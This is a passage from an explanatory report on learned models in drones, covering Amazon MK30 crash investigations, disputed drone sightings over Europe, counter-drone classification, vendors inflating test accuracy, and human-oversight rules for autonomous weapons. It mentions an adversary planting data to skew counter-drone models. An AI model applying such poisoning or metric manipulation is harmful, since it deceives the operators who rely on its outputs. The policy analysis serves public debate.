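Amazon had also removed a backup sensor that the previous drone carried. Bloomberg's sources thought the sensor would probably have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and rejected the assumption that a different system would have prevented an accident, according to Futurism's *Droning On*. Either way, the finding concerns a distance reading and the software's response to it, and doesn't identify a learned model as the cause.

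The next crash happened on 21 February 2025, during a test of how the MK30 handles obstacles. Amazon staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and struck the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then took off again without a command, began to swing and crashed. The NTSB attributed the accident to the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. It didn't establish whether the software had failed to detect the cart or had detected it and descended anyway, so it is unclear whether a better detector would have helped.

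Later that year, two MK30s on delivery flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Workers had put the crane up between 07:30 and 08:00 that morning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, so a map made the day before could not have shown it. The first drone hit it at about 09:49, according to the NTSB (2025), and the second at about 09:58, according to a separate NTSB record. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

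The crane collisions are the most likely of these crashes to have involved a learned model, because a drone can't rely on its map to avoid a new obstacle and has to detect it with its own sensors. The NTSB's factual records contain no statement that such a model failed. Press reports are also unclear about the MK30's sensors. DroneDJ (2025) writes that the drone relies solely on cameras and backup software, which is hard to reconcile with the lidar in the NTSB documents.

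A further incident in Waco, Texas, caused only minor damage. The NTSB declined to investigate it, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, did look into it. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, when something goes wrong, Amazon's MK30 drone switches to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear place to land. Amazon tests this by simulating fog and blocked landing sites.

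In both December and October, a second drone crashed within ten minutes of the first. The crane operator was still examining the first impact when the second drone arrived. Drones in a fleet run the same software, so when one meets a condition it can't handle, the next will probably fail there too. Stopping all flights in the area after an unexplained loss would be a simple safeguard if somebody notices the loss quickly. Rare faults will also matter more as fleets grow. FLYING reports that Amazon wants to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030. At that volume, one crash per million deliveries would mean 500 crashes a year.

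### How far the civilian record applies to war

A witness saw the crane collisions, and American investigators published the times to the minute. In Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, accounts differ on which drone carried the computer that investigators read. Civilian operators can correct a fault once they know about it, but an army that never learns whom a strike killed may not know that a fault exists. Amazon resumed flights in March 2025, about three months after the December crashes, with new altitude sensing that the FAA had approved.

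Errors are also easier to publish in civilian work. Gotovac and colleagues listed all 370 of their model's false alarms by site, while Ukraine's published figures for Avengers include no false-alarm rate. The comparison is a little unfair to Ukraine, because publishing a detector's weaknesses would help Russia hide its vehicles.

Hazards such as rain and cranes don't adapt to a drone's mistakes. Missing people may be hard to see, and frightened children sometimes hide from searchers, but they don't study the detector to learn what it misses. A rescue team can therefore reuse its measurements of the detector's performance next season if the terrain, camera and weather are similar. An army's measurements may be out of date as soon as the enemy changes its camouflage, and a police force may have the same problem with suspects who learn how its drones search. Good results from mountain rescue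 support using similar software to find people in the open, but they are weak evidence of how well it will work against someone trying to defeat it.

### How aviation regulators treat learned models

In guidance from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency classifies machine-learning software by the role it leaves to people. Level 1 software assists a person, level 2 software works with a person in a team, and level 3 software decides and acts by itself, whether or not a person can override it. Software that suggests a landing site to a pilot would be level 1, while software that chooses the site and lands there alone would be level 3. The guidance covered only the first two levels, and it asked developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to show that the training data represent them. By that standard, the July pictures from Učka would not have been enough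 to train a model for a search in October fog.

Such rules mainly concern safe flight. A detector that misses a hiker in pictures on a rescuer's laptop doesn't endanger other aircraft, so an aviation regulator may have no reason to examine it, and the rescue service has to test it instead.

In the United States, the main restriction is on how far a drone may fly from its pilot. Under the rules known as Part 107, most commercial drones must stay within sight of the pilot or a chain of observers unless the operator gets a waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that this is a serious limitation after disasters, when crews may need to inspect dozens of miles. Part 107 also covers only drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg), which excludes the MK30. The Tolleson drones flew under an FAA exemption.

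In August 2025, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed Part 108, which would make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine. The law firm Knobbe Martens lists deliveries, farming and surveying among the rule's intended uses. The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule. It sent the final text to the White House for review on 10 July, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026), and had not made it public by mid-July.

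DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over which aircraft must give way. The proposal would generally give drones priority over crewed aircraft. One exception is crewed aircraft that broadcast their position by a radio system called ADS-B (PolicyRisk, *FAA Reopens Debate on Drones Flying Beyond Pilot's Line of Sight*, 2026). The FAA reopened public consultation on this point in January 2026.

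This dispute affects how much a drone has to rely on a learned model. A radio receiver is enough to avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. If drones also had to give way to aircraft that don't, they would have to detect them with their own sensors, and a camera system would probably need a learned model to pick out an aircraft that appears as only a few pixels against cloud. Missing an aircraft could cause a fatal collision. False alarms would also be dangerous, because a drone that dives to avoid a nonexistent aircraft may hit something on the ground.

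## Unidentified drones and deception in hybrid warfare

A drone whose operator wants to stay hidden won't broadcast its position, so air traffic controllers can't track it as they track airliners. Some sensors can pick up the radio signals between a drone and its pilot, but only where somebody has installed them. According to *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026), a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, Europe's radars suit fast, high-flying aircraft and could not reliably track small drones near the ground. When people began reporting drones over airports and military bases in the autumn of 2025, officials often had little evidence beyond witness accounts.

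### Why drones suit deniable campaigns

In a preface to Sprengel's paper on hybrid warfare, Johann Schmid writes that drones suit it because they are fairly cheap and easy to fly, and because a state can hand them to a proxy force. Hiding who sent them also creates confusion and can paralyse an opponent's decision-making. A defender who can't tell a hobbyist's drone from a foreign army's doesn't know whether to respond with the police or the military.

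In *Physical Manifestations of Ambiguity*, a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, Dyson (2025) separates doubt about who operates a drone from doubt about its purpose and capabilities. Armies bought drones to reduce uncertainty, but so many people now fly them, for so many reasons, that a single sighting is harder to interpret. Dyson also treats the drone as an "ambiguous actor" that itself influences how people behave. Events in Denmark suggest that believing a drone is present may be enough to influence people, even when there is no drone.

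### Confirmed, explained and unresolved sightings

The first and clearest case was on the night of 9–10 September 2025, when up to 24 Russian drones entered Polish airspace and Polish and Dutch fighters took off in response. Investigators had wreckage to examine, so there was little doubt about the drones' origin, but their purpose was less certain. Edwards and colleagues think the raid let Russia observe how NATO's air defences react, but they accept that some drones aimed at Ukraine drift across the border.

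On 22 September 2025, Copenhagen Airport closed for about four hours. Police said the next day that a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over it, according to AP's *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called it the most serious attack on Danish critical infrastructure to date. By that Friday, police had counted more than 500 possible drones in 24 hours, and Billund airport had closed briefly over a suspected drone that turned out to be a star, according to Reuters' *'Shining star in the sky' highlights Denmark's drone anxiety* (2025). Nine months later, police closed the Copenhagen case without a suspect and could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been there, according to Jeppesen and Rasmussen's *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026).

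The Danish military is more confident about sightings at its own bases. In *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), its Defence Command concludes from soldiers' observations and technical data that several of the almost 200 reports Danish units sent in over two weeks involved drones, but it does not say how many. At one air base, personnel jammed suspected drones over about six hours and fired a shotgun at one, but nobody found a crashed drone afterwards.

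The Dutch newspaper Trouw counted about 60 reports of drone incidents across 11 countries from August to November 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025).

| What Trouw found | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed Russian drones, in Poland, Romania and Moldova | 4 |
| Hobby or tourist drones | 3 |
| Objects that were not drones, such as aircraft or stars | 11 |
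| No evidence to confirm a drone or its origin | 40 |

Seven of the 18 resolved reports involved drones. The share may differ among the 40 unresolved reports, because a drone that crashes in a field is much easier to identify than one that flies away.

Drones continued to disrupt European airspace in 2026. Luxembourg's airport closed again on 21 September after drone sightings (Chronicle.lu, *Luxembourg Airport Closes Again Following Drone Sightings*, 2026). Novaya Gazeta Europe counted at least 24 drone incidents in the Baltic states between the start of 2025 and May 2026 (*At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states*, 2026). Some of the drones straying into the region are Ukrainian. At least four entered Baltic airspace on the night of 10–11 November, while Ukraine was attacking north-west Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as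 Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). A defender who assumed that every military drone near the Russian border was Russian could blame the wrong country.

### The argument over a Russian campaign

Edwards and colleagues collected 144 reported incidents between August 2024 and February 2026 and judge it "highly likely" that the Kremlin ran a drone campaign over Europe. They also think it likely that some of the drones took off from ships linked to Russia, including tankers from the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil around sanctions. They base their case on the overall pattern and don't claim that every report was accurate or that every drone was Russian. Reports averaged 22.5 a month between September and December 2025, up from four. About half the reported incidents were over military sites, and most were at night. Witnesses often described something larger than a hobby drone.

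Their best single case is from February 2026, when the Swedish military jammed a drone near the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle and assessed that a Russian spy ship had launched it. They also emphasize a January 2025 incident at the Danish port of Køge, where police confirmed up to 20 large drones flying in formation.

The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia’s “shadow fleet” to drones in Europe* summarizes a rebuttal by specialists at the website Dronewatch. They point out that no intercepted signal, wreckage or video connects any of the 144 incidents to a particular ship. They also say that investigators traced a sighting at the British air base at Lakenheath to an American F-15, that one Belgian case was a police helicopter, and that some of the suspected ships were more than 100 km from the sighting. The distance is a much weaker objection than the lack of physical evidence,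 because one of the Russian drones that might have been used has a range of 500 km.

The pattern also has other possible explanations. After Copenhagen, more people were watching the sky, and the Danish Defence Command notes that its reports increased as it strengthened surveillance. Bases have guards on duty all night, so they will produce more night-time reports than unguarded sites. German air traffic control recorded a much smaller increase, from 141 drone-related disturbances at airports in 2024 to 192 in 2025, according to Euronews (2025), although the 2025 figure dates from November.

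Edwards and colleagues reply that with such poor sensors, few reports would be confirmed even if the drones were real. True, but few would be confirmed if the drones weren't real, so the low confirmation rate supports neither side. They then suggest that a high rate of false reports fits Russia's plan, because confusion hides the real flights. But if true and false reports both support the theory, it is hard to see what number of reports could count against it.

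Russia has probably flown some drones over western and northern Europe, and the carrier incident is reasonable evidence of at least one. The size of any campaign is unknown. DW (2025) reported that Holger Münch, head of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, suspected a state actor was involved in the more than 1,000 suspicious flights over Germany in 2025, but said it wasn't certain that Russia was guiding all of them.

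### Shots at the wrong object

In February 2026, US Customs and Border Protection used a military laser near El Paso, Texas, to shoot down what officials believed was a Mexican cartel's drone. An unnamed official told NPR (2026) that it now appears to have been a party balloon, and a source in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser* (2026) also described it as a balloon. The Federal Aviation Administration ordered the airspace closed for ten days but reopened it within hours. About two weeks later, the military used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone, according to members of Congress quoted in Michigan Public's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026).

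These reports mostly concern who authorized the laser and who failed to tell whom, so neither shot is known to have been caused by a learned model's failure. The second shot was also a different kind of mistake from the first, because software that correctly labelled the object "drone" would not have prevented it. The crew needed to know whose drone it was, and a shared list of friendly flights might have been enough.

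On 28 September 2025, soldiers at the Borris training area in Denmark fired 43 rifle shots at a supposed drone. At about 20:05, someone checked an earlier sighting on a flight-tracking service, which showed an airliner at 2,800 metres. Ten minutes later, several witnesses saw an object over the camp and estimated its height at 150 to 200 metres. The soldiers fired at about 20:20. The Defence Command found no relevant flights at that time and considers it unlikely that the soldiers shot at a crewed aircraft.

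Journalists at the Danish broadcaster DR disagree. According to Militarnyi's *Hybrid War Against Ourselves*, they found that a Norwegian passenger plane was over the area at the same time and that its lights and propeller noise matched the soldiers' descriptions. The timing is also disputed. A post in the Metabunk forum thread *Copenhagen airport closure due to reported drone activity* relays a Danish television report that residents were already messaging each other about the shots at 20:09.

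The witnesses' estimate of height can't settle the matter. At night a person sees only how wide an object appears, which depends on its real width divided by its distance. Take an aircraft with a 27-metre wingspan passing overhead at 2,800 metres. A drone at 175 metres would look equally wide if its span were:

27 × 175 / 2,800 ≈ 1.7 metres

An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second at that height would also seem to cross the sky as fast as the drone flying at about 6 metres a second. Experienced marksmen can't resolve this ambiguity by watching for five minutes, but a device that measures distance would. The Defence Command now lists distance measurement among the capabilities it needs.

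### From detection to response

Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, divide counter-drone work into seven steps: prevention, detection, tracking, classification, judging intent, engagement and later forensic work. They see a role for learned models in detection, tracking and classification.

Small drones are hard to detect because they often fly low, where their radar echoes mix with those from trees and buildings. A model can learn which sequences of echoes usually come from a drone. Classification then separates drones from birds, balloons and aeroplanes. This would have been useful in Lithuania on 11 November, when observers detected four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons coming from Belarus, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

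An operator's intent is harder to determine, though a defender can sometimes act without knowing it. *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Poland's military authorized shooting down a Russian drone, then held fire when it turned east. Software can predict where a drone will be in two minutes. It can't tell whether the operator planned the turn or the navigation failed, but in either case the drone was no longer heading into Poland.

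Edwards and colleagues divide attribution into three questions, and a learned model can help less with each successive one. The first is whether the hardware is Russian. A model may be able to match a shape or radio signal to a known type of drone, unless the operator used a type that anyone can buy. The second is who launched it, from where and on whose orders. Software could search shipping records for nearby vessels that had stopped broadcasting their position, but this would only give investigators a list of suspects. The third is whether the Kremlin directed a single campaign or separate incidents only look like one, which depends on orders and relationships that airport sensors don't record.

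The response depends on law and on what lies below the drone. Danish officials decided not to shoot over Copenhagen because of the people and aircraft at the airport. The Defence Command points out that under international law only a state can violate another state's sovereignty, so officials must know who owns a drone before they can call its flight a violation. Until then, an unauthorized flight is normally a police matter. An airport can close a runway to protect passengers without knowing who sent the object, so governments don't have to rush attribution to keep people safe.

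Even a well-equipped defender may never determine where an intruding drone came from or what happened to it. On 27 November 2026, Latvia sent an interceptor drone after an intruder that had briefly crossed its border. The interceptor returned, but its flight did not establish the intruder's origin or whether anything had destroyed it, according to Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*.

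### Probability hacking

Janssens and Middeldorp use the term "probability hacking" for adjusting data or performance measures to make a model look more accurate than it is. They illustrate it with two invented scenarios. In the first, a start-up wins a contract for radar software without disclosing that it trained and tested the model only on fixed-wing drones. Attackers then bring a drone with rotors to a public event, and it does not appear on the security officer's screen. In the second, an army requires 85% accuracy. The manufacturer trains its model on clear-weather data, and an employee manipulates the result to reach that figure. During a hailstorm, the system triggers too early, the commander acts on it, and attackers destroy the base before the defenders can fire again.

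They argue that a commander can't check such a model in real time, because it processes more data than a person can review, and a commander who could do the same work unaided wouldn't need the software. The commander therefore has to be able to trust the output "blindly", which is reasonable only if somebody has checked the development process beforehand. They propose pre-registration, in which the seller must record the model's research design in advance, along with any later updates. They hold governments, not the officer on duty, responsible for demanding this.

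Suppose a drone-detection model has a true accuracy of 80% and must classify at least 85 of 100 recordings correctly to pass a test. It has about a 13% chance of passing a single test. If the manufacturer runs ten tests, each on fresh recordings, and reports only the best result, the chance rises to about 75%. A buyer who knows that there were ten tests can discount the result. The 85% target is also a poor one, because software that never raised an alarm would pass if only 15 of the 100 recordings contained a drone.

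Because the scenarios are invented, they don't show how common the practice is. The start-up's failure is mostly due to ordinary distribution shift, though hiding the limits of the training data made it worse. The argument about commanders goes too far, because an officer who can't recalculate the output can still look out of the window at the hail or check whether a camera shows anything where the radar does. To do this, the officer has to know that the developers never tested the model in hail. Pre-registration would record that fact, but someone would still have to show it on the officer's screen.

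### Labels, adaptation and the cost of mistakes

Counter-drone developers need recordings with correct labels, and the European incidents produced few. Until 29 September 2025, the Danish military headed its internal reports "drone incident" even when nobody had validated the sighting. A model trained on those headings could learn to classify airliners as drones. On 27 September, Defence Command Denmark's *Regarding drones over Denmark* publicly confirmed drones at several sites, although the military later said it had no rigorous system for validating reports at the time. The military also had no record of normal drone activity over its bases, so it couldn't have trained software to recognize unusual activity.

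As in war, an opponent who changes behaviour can make good data outdated. In hybrid warfare, the opponent may also influence the data, because it chooses which flights the defenders record. Edwards and colleagues suspect that Russia wants low-level intrusions to seem normal. A model trained on months of such intrusions could learn to treat them as normal. Planted data of this kind is so far a theoretical concern, whereas the Danish labelling problem is documented.

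False alarms can also lead to escalation. Denmark banned civilian drones nationwide for five days, called up reservists and received several hundred allied troops and advisers, according to OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre. Some of this was sensible protection for two European summits, and Frederiksen avoided directly blaming Russia. But the Danish researcher Rasmus Dahlberg told DR that if there were no hostile drones, Denmark was in effect waging "a hybrid war against ourselves". An automated system that issued confident labels within seconds could leave ministers even less time to question them. If Russia was watching, the response may also have shown it how Denmark and its allies react.

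After a missed drone, airport staff may stop trusting the detection system when it finds nothing. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that a reported drone is real. If a system that detects 90% of drones finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%, and the manager may decide to reopen the airport. If the system detects only half of drones, the chance is still about 18%. If staff disregard negative results altogether, any phoned-in sighting could keep the airport closed.

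### Unaided observers make the same mistakes

People made most of the documented errors without any machine-learning model. sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn’t* (2026), drawing on the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet, describes the airport worker who first raised the alarm in Copenhagen. She reported two large drones and later described propellers at the corners of one, though she had never seen a drone in person. Police concluded that a colleague's video showed a training plane and a reflection in the camera lens. When police sent up a helicopter to look for the drones, another worker reported it as a drone. The White House said many of the drones reported over New Jersey and nearby states in 2024 were probably crewed aeroplanes, according to DroneDJ (2025).

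This is a strong reason to install better sensors and use learned models with them. A counter-drone model should be compared with a frightened person looking at a light, and even a mediocre model might do better. But this is only a reason to expect an improvement, and even the best of the thermal-image drone detectors described earlier missed many of their targets. Some useful checks, such as comparing a sighting with the positions that airliners broadcast, don't need a learned model.

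A flawed model could also raise the same false alarm at every airport that uses it, whereas one nervous witness can close only one. Investigators can also go back to a witness, and when journalists showed the Copenhagen worker the video again, she agreed that it could easily be a small plane. To re-examine a model's output, investigators would need the original sensor data, and even that may not be enough. According to *Copenhagen airport closure due to reported drone activity*, the Technical University of Denmark spent eight months analysing the airport's radar data and still could not rule out drones.

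## Human oversight: rules, proposals and trials

Governments usually respond to concerns about machine error by promising that a person will stay in charge. Their rules rarely specify what the person must look at, how long the check should take or what happens if the person refuses. Two armies can therefore follow very different practices and both claim to keep a human in control.

### What the military rules require

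American policy rests on the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of one weapon. Commanders can also exercise judgment in advance, by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

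The directive requires testers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. If its software changes, for example through further learning, testers must evaluate it again. Autonomous weapons covered by the senior review also need approval from three top officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive that review if there is an urgent military need, but the department must then notify Congress.

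The testing rule is demanding if taken literally. A detector that cannot detect people at dusk would fail it, unless commanders committed to using the weapon only in daylight. The rule would not apply to software that only ranks targets.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". But the directive provides for weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The official was either using "in the loop" very loosely or describing a practice that the written policy does not guarantee.

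On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS. It also directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some Biden administration restrictions, according to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 wording remains the safest guide to the rule.

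In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the rule into law, including the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require autonomous weapons to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, which investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to reconstruct from wreckage.

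Some of these requirements would be hard to meet under jamming, because a drone that loses contact would need a fail-safe, such as flying into an empty field. The fail-safe would abort many of the attacks that armies buy terminal guidance to carry out.

The draft also proposes a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would help engineers, but no one could calculate a failure rate from it without a count of all missions. The office that would check whether the weapons work in realistic conditions faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

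Much of the committee's text follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by two Democratic senators. The bill's stated purposes include a policy on "maximizing autonomy", and its supporters evidently see oversight as a condition for using more autonomous weapons. The draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported that it didn't specify what human judgement would look like. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges Congress to include robust limits in the final law.

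Suppliers' contracts are a weak substitute for public rules, because the Pentagon has resisted limits that companies set on the use of their models. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. In September, a federal appeals court upheld one of these, the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

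#### Rules outside American law

In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which has no legal force but has been endorsed by dozens of other states. It calls on endorsing states to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This is sensible, but none of the experiments described earlier randomly assigned people to training, so it isn't known which training would work.

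Ukraine's reported rule is simpler and requires a person to verify a target before a strike. The drone maker who described the ten-drone test near Bakhmut wanted to be free of this restriction, which suggests that officials enforce it. They also seem to make exceptions. The Octopus interceptor attacks other drones without approval for each one, and Ukrainian forces have tested drones that choose their own targets in Crimea. It is also unclear how much checking "verify" requires, because a pilot can lock on to a vehicle only 12 pixels wide.

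There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, although states have discussed one for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The convention's latest review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*), ended a day late without a mandate to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 member states decide by consensus, and that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate.

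Delegates asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia maintains that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that support binding rules or are open to negotiating them. But decisions require consensus, so any one of the 128 states can block them.

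### Meaningful human control

Supporters of a treaty often say it should preserve meaningful human control. The British campaign group Article 36 popularized the phrase in 2013. On 18 November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, used it again in *Autonomous weapons*, urging states to act now to preserve such control.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the scene. If a man in the field raises his hands, the commander has a reason to hold fire, so the drone's behaviour should change. The second, tracing, requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person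 who understood what the system could do and accepted moral responsibility for its effects.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a drone reliably breaks off an attack when someone surrenders, but its crew wrongly believes it can also recognize medics. Its behaviour tracks one important reason, but nobody in the crew understands its limits. If an officer approves a name in 20 seconds, a human is formally in the loop, but the system probably meets neither condition if that leaves no time for a real check.

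Critics reasonably object that the standard is vague, since a government could sign a treaty requiring "meaningful" control and then call its existing practice meaningful. But the tracking condition is easier to test than it looks. Testers could film the same man carrying a rifle, dropping it and raising his hands, and count how often the system's recommendation changes. Testing the tracing condition would require interviewing the crew about what the system can't recognize.

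### Approving every strike

Requiring a person to approve every strike lets that person use information the model lacks. An officer may know that the harvest began yesterday, or that an ambulance has asked to cross the field. In the probability example, an independent reviewer raised the share of correct alerts from 27% to about 62%. The rule is also easy to explain, and it ensures there is a named person to question after a mistake.

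Human approval is a much weaker safeguard when the reviewer has only the information that misled the system. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly hit a girls' school. NOTUS reports that the school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Published accounts don't establish what part AI played, but a second officer checking the same database would have seen the same label. Only a newer image or another source could have revealed the error.

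Time is the more practical obstacle. If the 67 alerts in the earlier example arrive within one hour, a single reviewer has:

3,600 seconds / 67 ≈ 54 seconds each

That leaves no time for breaks. If a careful check takes three minutes, the hour's alerts require:

67 × 3 / 60 = 3.35 reviewers

A unit would therefore need four reviewers on duty, or twelve to cover a day in eight-hour shifts. Even four would struggle, because alerts don't arrive evenly. If alerts arrive at random and checks vary widely around an average of three minutes, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about three minutes before a check begins. The average alert would then take about six minutes to clear, long enough for a man to walk 500 metres. A fifth reviewer would cut the average wait to about 36 seconds.

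The unit could reduce the work by using the stricter threshold described earlier. The model would then produce about 17 alerts, which would take 51 minutes to check, but it would miss eight of the 20 targets instead of two. A commander therefore has to choose between more staff, shorter checks and more missed targets. If a written rule requires approval but sets no minimum checking time or staffing level, whoever is under most pressure will make that choice.

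For interceptors, even 54 seconds may be too long. If a drone has lost its link, a strict approval rule would forbid an attack unless the person had already picked the target. Fibre-optic drones avoid this problem.

### Limits on area, time and type of target

Some governments and the ICRC want commanders to set limits before launch. In its 2021 position, the ICRC recommended using autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature and only where no civilians are present, and limiting how long and over how wide an area they operate. Commanders can then make the judgement while they still have time to think, and without needing a working link to the drone.

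A short time limit can reduce the danger considerably. Suppose a commander has checked that an area is empty, and civilians enter it at an average rate of one every ten hours. The chance that at least one has entered after t hours is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

After ten minutes it is under 2%, after two hours 18% and after a full day 91%, so a drone that must attack or crash within ten minutes is a very different weapon from one that waits overnight, even if both run the same model.

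The calculation depends on the rate at which people enter the area, which nobody near a front line really knows. A single radio warning could send a whole village across the field. Limits on area and time also do not protect people who were there from the start. For example, the limits in the reported ten-drone test would not have protected a medic who was already in the area.

A rule that allowed attacks only on radar transmitters or battle tanks would protect a farmer with a hoe as long as the classifier worked. It would give less protection if it allowed attacks on objects also found in civilian life, such as propane tanks. The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia appears to have been set to target a propane tank, and its operators sent it to a petrol station.

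### Control across design, testing and deployment

By the time an alert reaches an officer, other people have chosen the training images, the list of labels and the alert threshold. Some researchers therefore want to treat human control as something people exercise throughout a system's life. A developer who finds that camouflage defeats a detector can add better training data or warn buyers, which an officer with 54 seconds to respond cannot do.

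This approach fits the model tests well, because most of the serious errors in them were present before anyone saw the output. It also covers decision support if governments accept CSIS's argument that targeting software is part of a weapon. The Senate's proposed testing rules and the pre-registration of counter-drone models would be practical ways to apply it.

Sharing responsibility among developers, testers and commanders can leave nobody accountable. After a bad strike, the developer can blame the commander for using the model in snow, while the commander blames the tester who approved it. Someone would need authority over the whole chain, including the power to withdraw a system. Reviews could also be too slow. Ukrainian developers can add a new type of drone to an acoustic classifier in about a week, so a review lasting months would leave units with an outdated model. A short standard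 test after each update might be a tolerable compromise, if somebody keeps adding new camouflage and weather conditions to it.

### A ban on autonomous targeting

Campaigners for a ban argue that no test can fix the underlying problem, because combatant status isn't visible. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, particularly wants to prohibit autonomous systems that target people. In 2021 the ICRC also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, but it would permit some others within limits.

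There is a good case for banning only autonomous weapons that target people. Tanks and radars can be recognized by how they look or sound, but a wounded soldier, a prisoner and a farmer may all look alike. An absolute rule also leaves an officer under pressure less to interpret than a standard such as "appropriate" does.

The main objection is that outsiders could hardly verify compliance. As with the Altius, an army could change the person's role overnight without changing the hardware. Inspectors would need access to code and mission records, which armies keep secret. Russia and the United States are also opposed, so the states with the most relevant weapons might not join.

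A ban on autonomous targeting would also fail to cover many ambiguous decisions. An army could comply fully while its officers approved thousands of software-generated names, because a person would still formally select each target. Decision support would therefore need separate rules.

### Stricter limits on civilian harm

International law scholars Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany propose stricter limits on civilian harm for AI-assisted strikes. The law of armed conflict already forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Armies sometimes apply this rule by capping the number of civilian deaths a commander may accept for a given target.

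One reason to lower the ceiling is that the person targeted may also be a civilian. Let p be the probability that this person is a fighter and c the expected number of bystanders killed. The expected number of civilian deaths for each fighter killed is:

(c + 1 − p) / p

With two bystanders and a 95% chance of a correct identification, the result is about 2.2. At 62%, the figure for alerts that passed review in the earlier example, it rises to about 3.8. To bring it back to 2.2, the commander would have to reduce the expected number of bystanders to about one. A ceiling that does not account for doubt about the target's identity therefore permits more harm than it appears to.

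The same arithmetic also supports the main objection, because only the value of p matters and a human informant can be less reliable than software. A rule triggered by AI would be stricter on a good model than on a bad informant. It would also give officers a reason to leave the software out of the record. Linking the ceiling to the measured reliability of any source would be fairer, but armies often lack such measurements, so a stricter limit for unproven software could serve as a temporary precaution.

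### The tested machine and the tired operator

A person is not always the safer judge, though several of these proposals assume so. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) opens a case for human judgement with a US Ranger platoon twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. That much fatigue is dangerous. Williamson and Feyer (2000) kept 39 people awake and found that after 17 to 19 hours, they performed as poorly on some tests as they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries.

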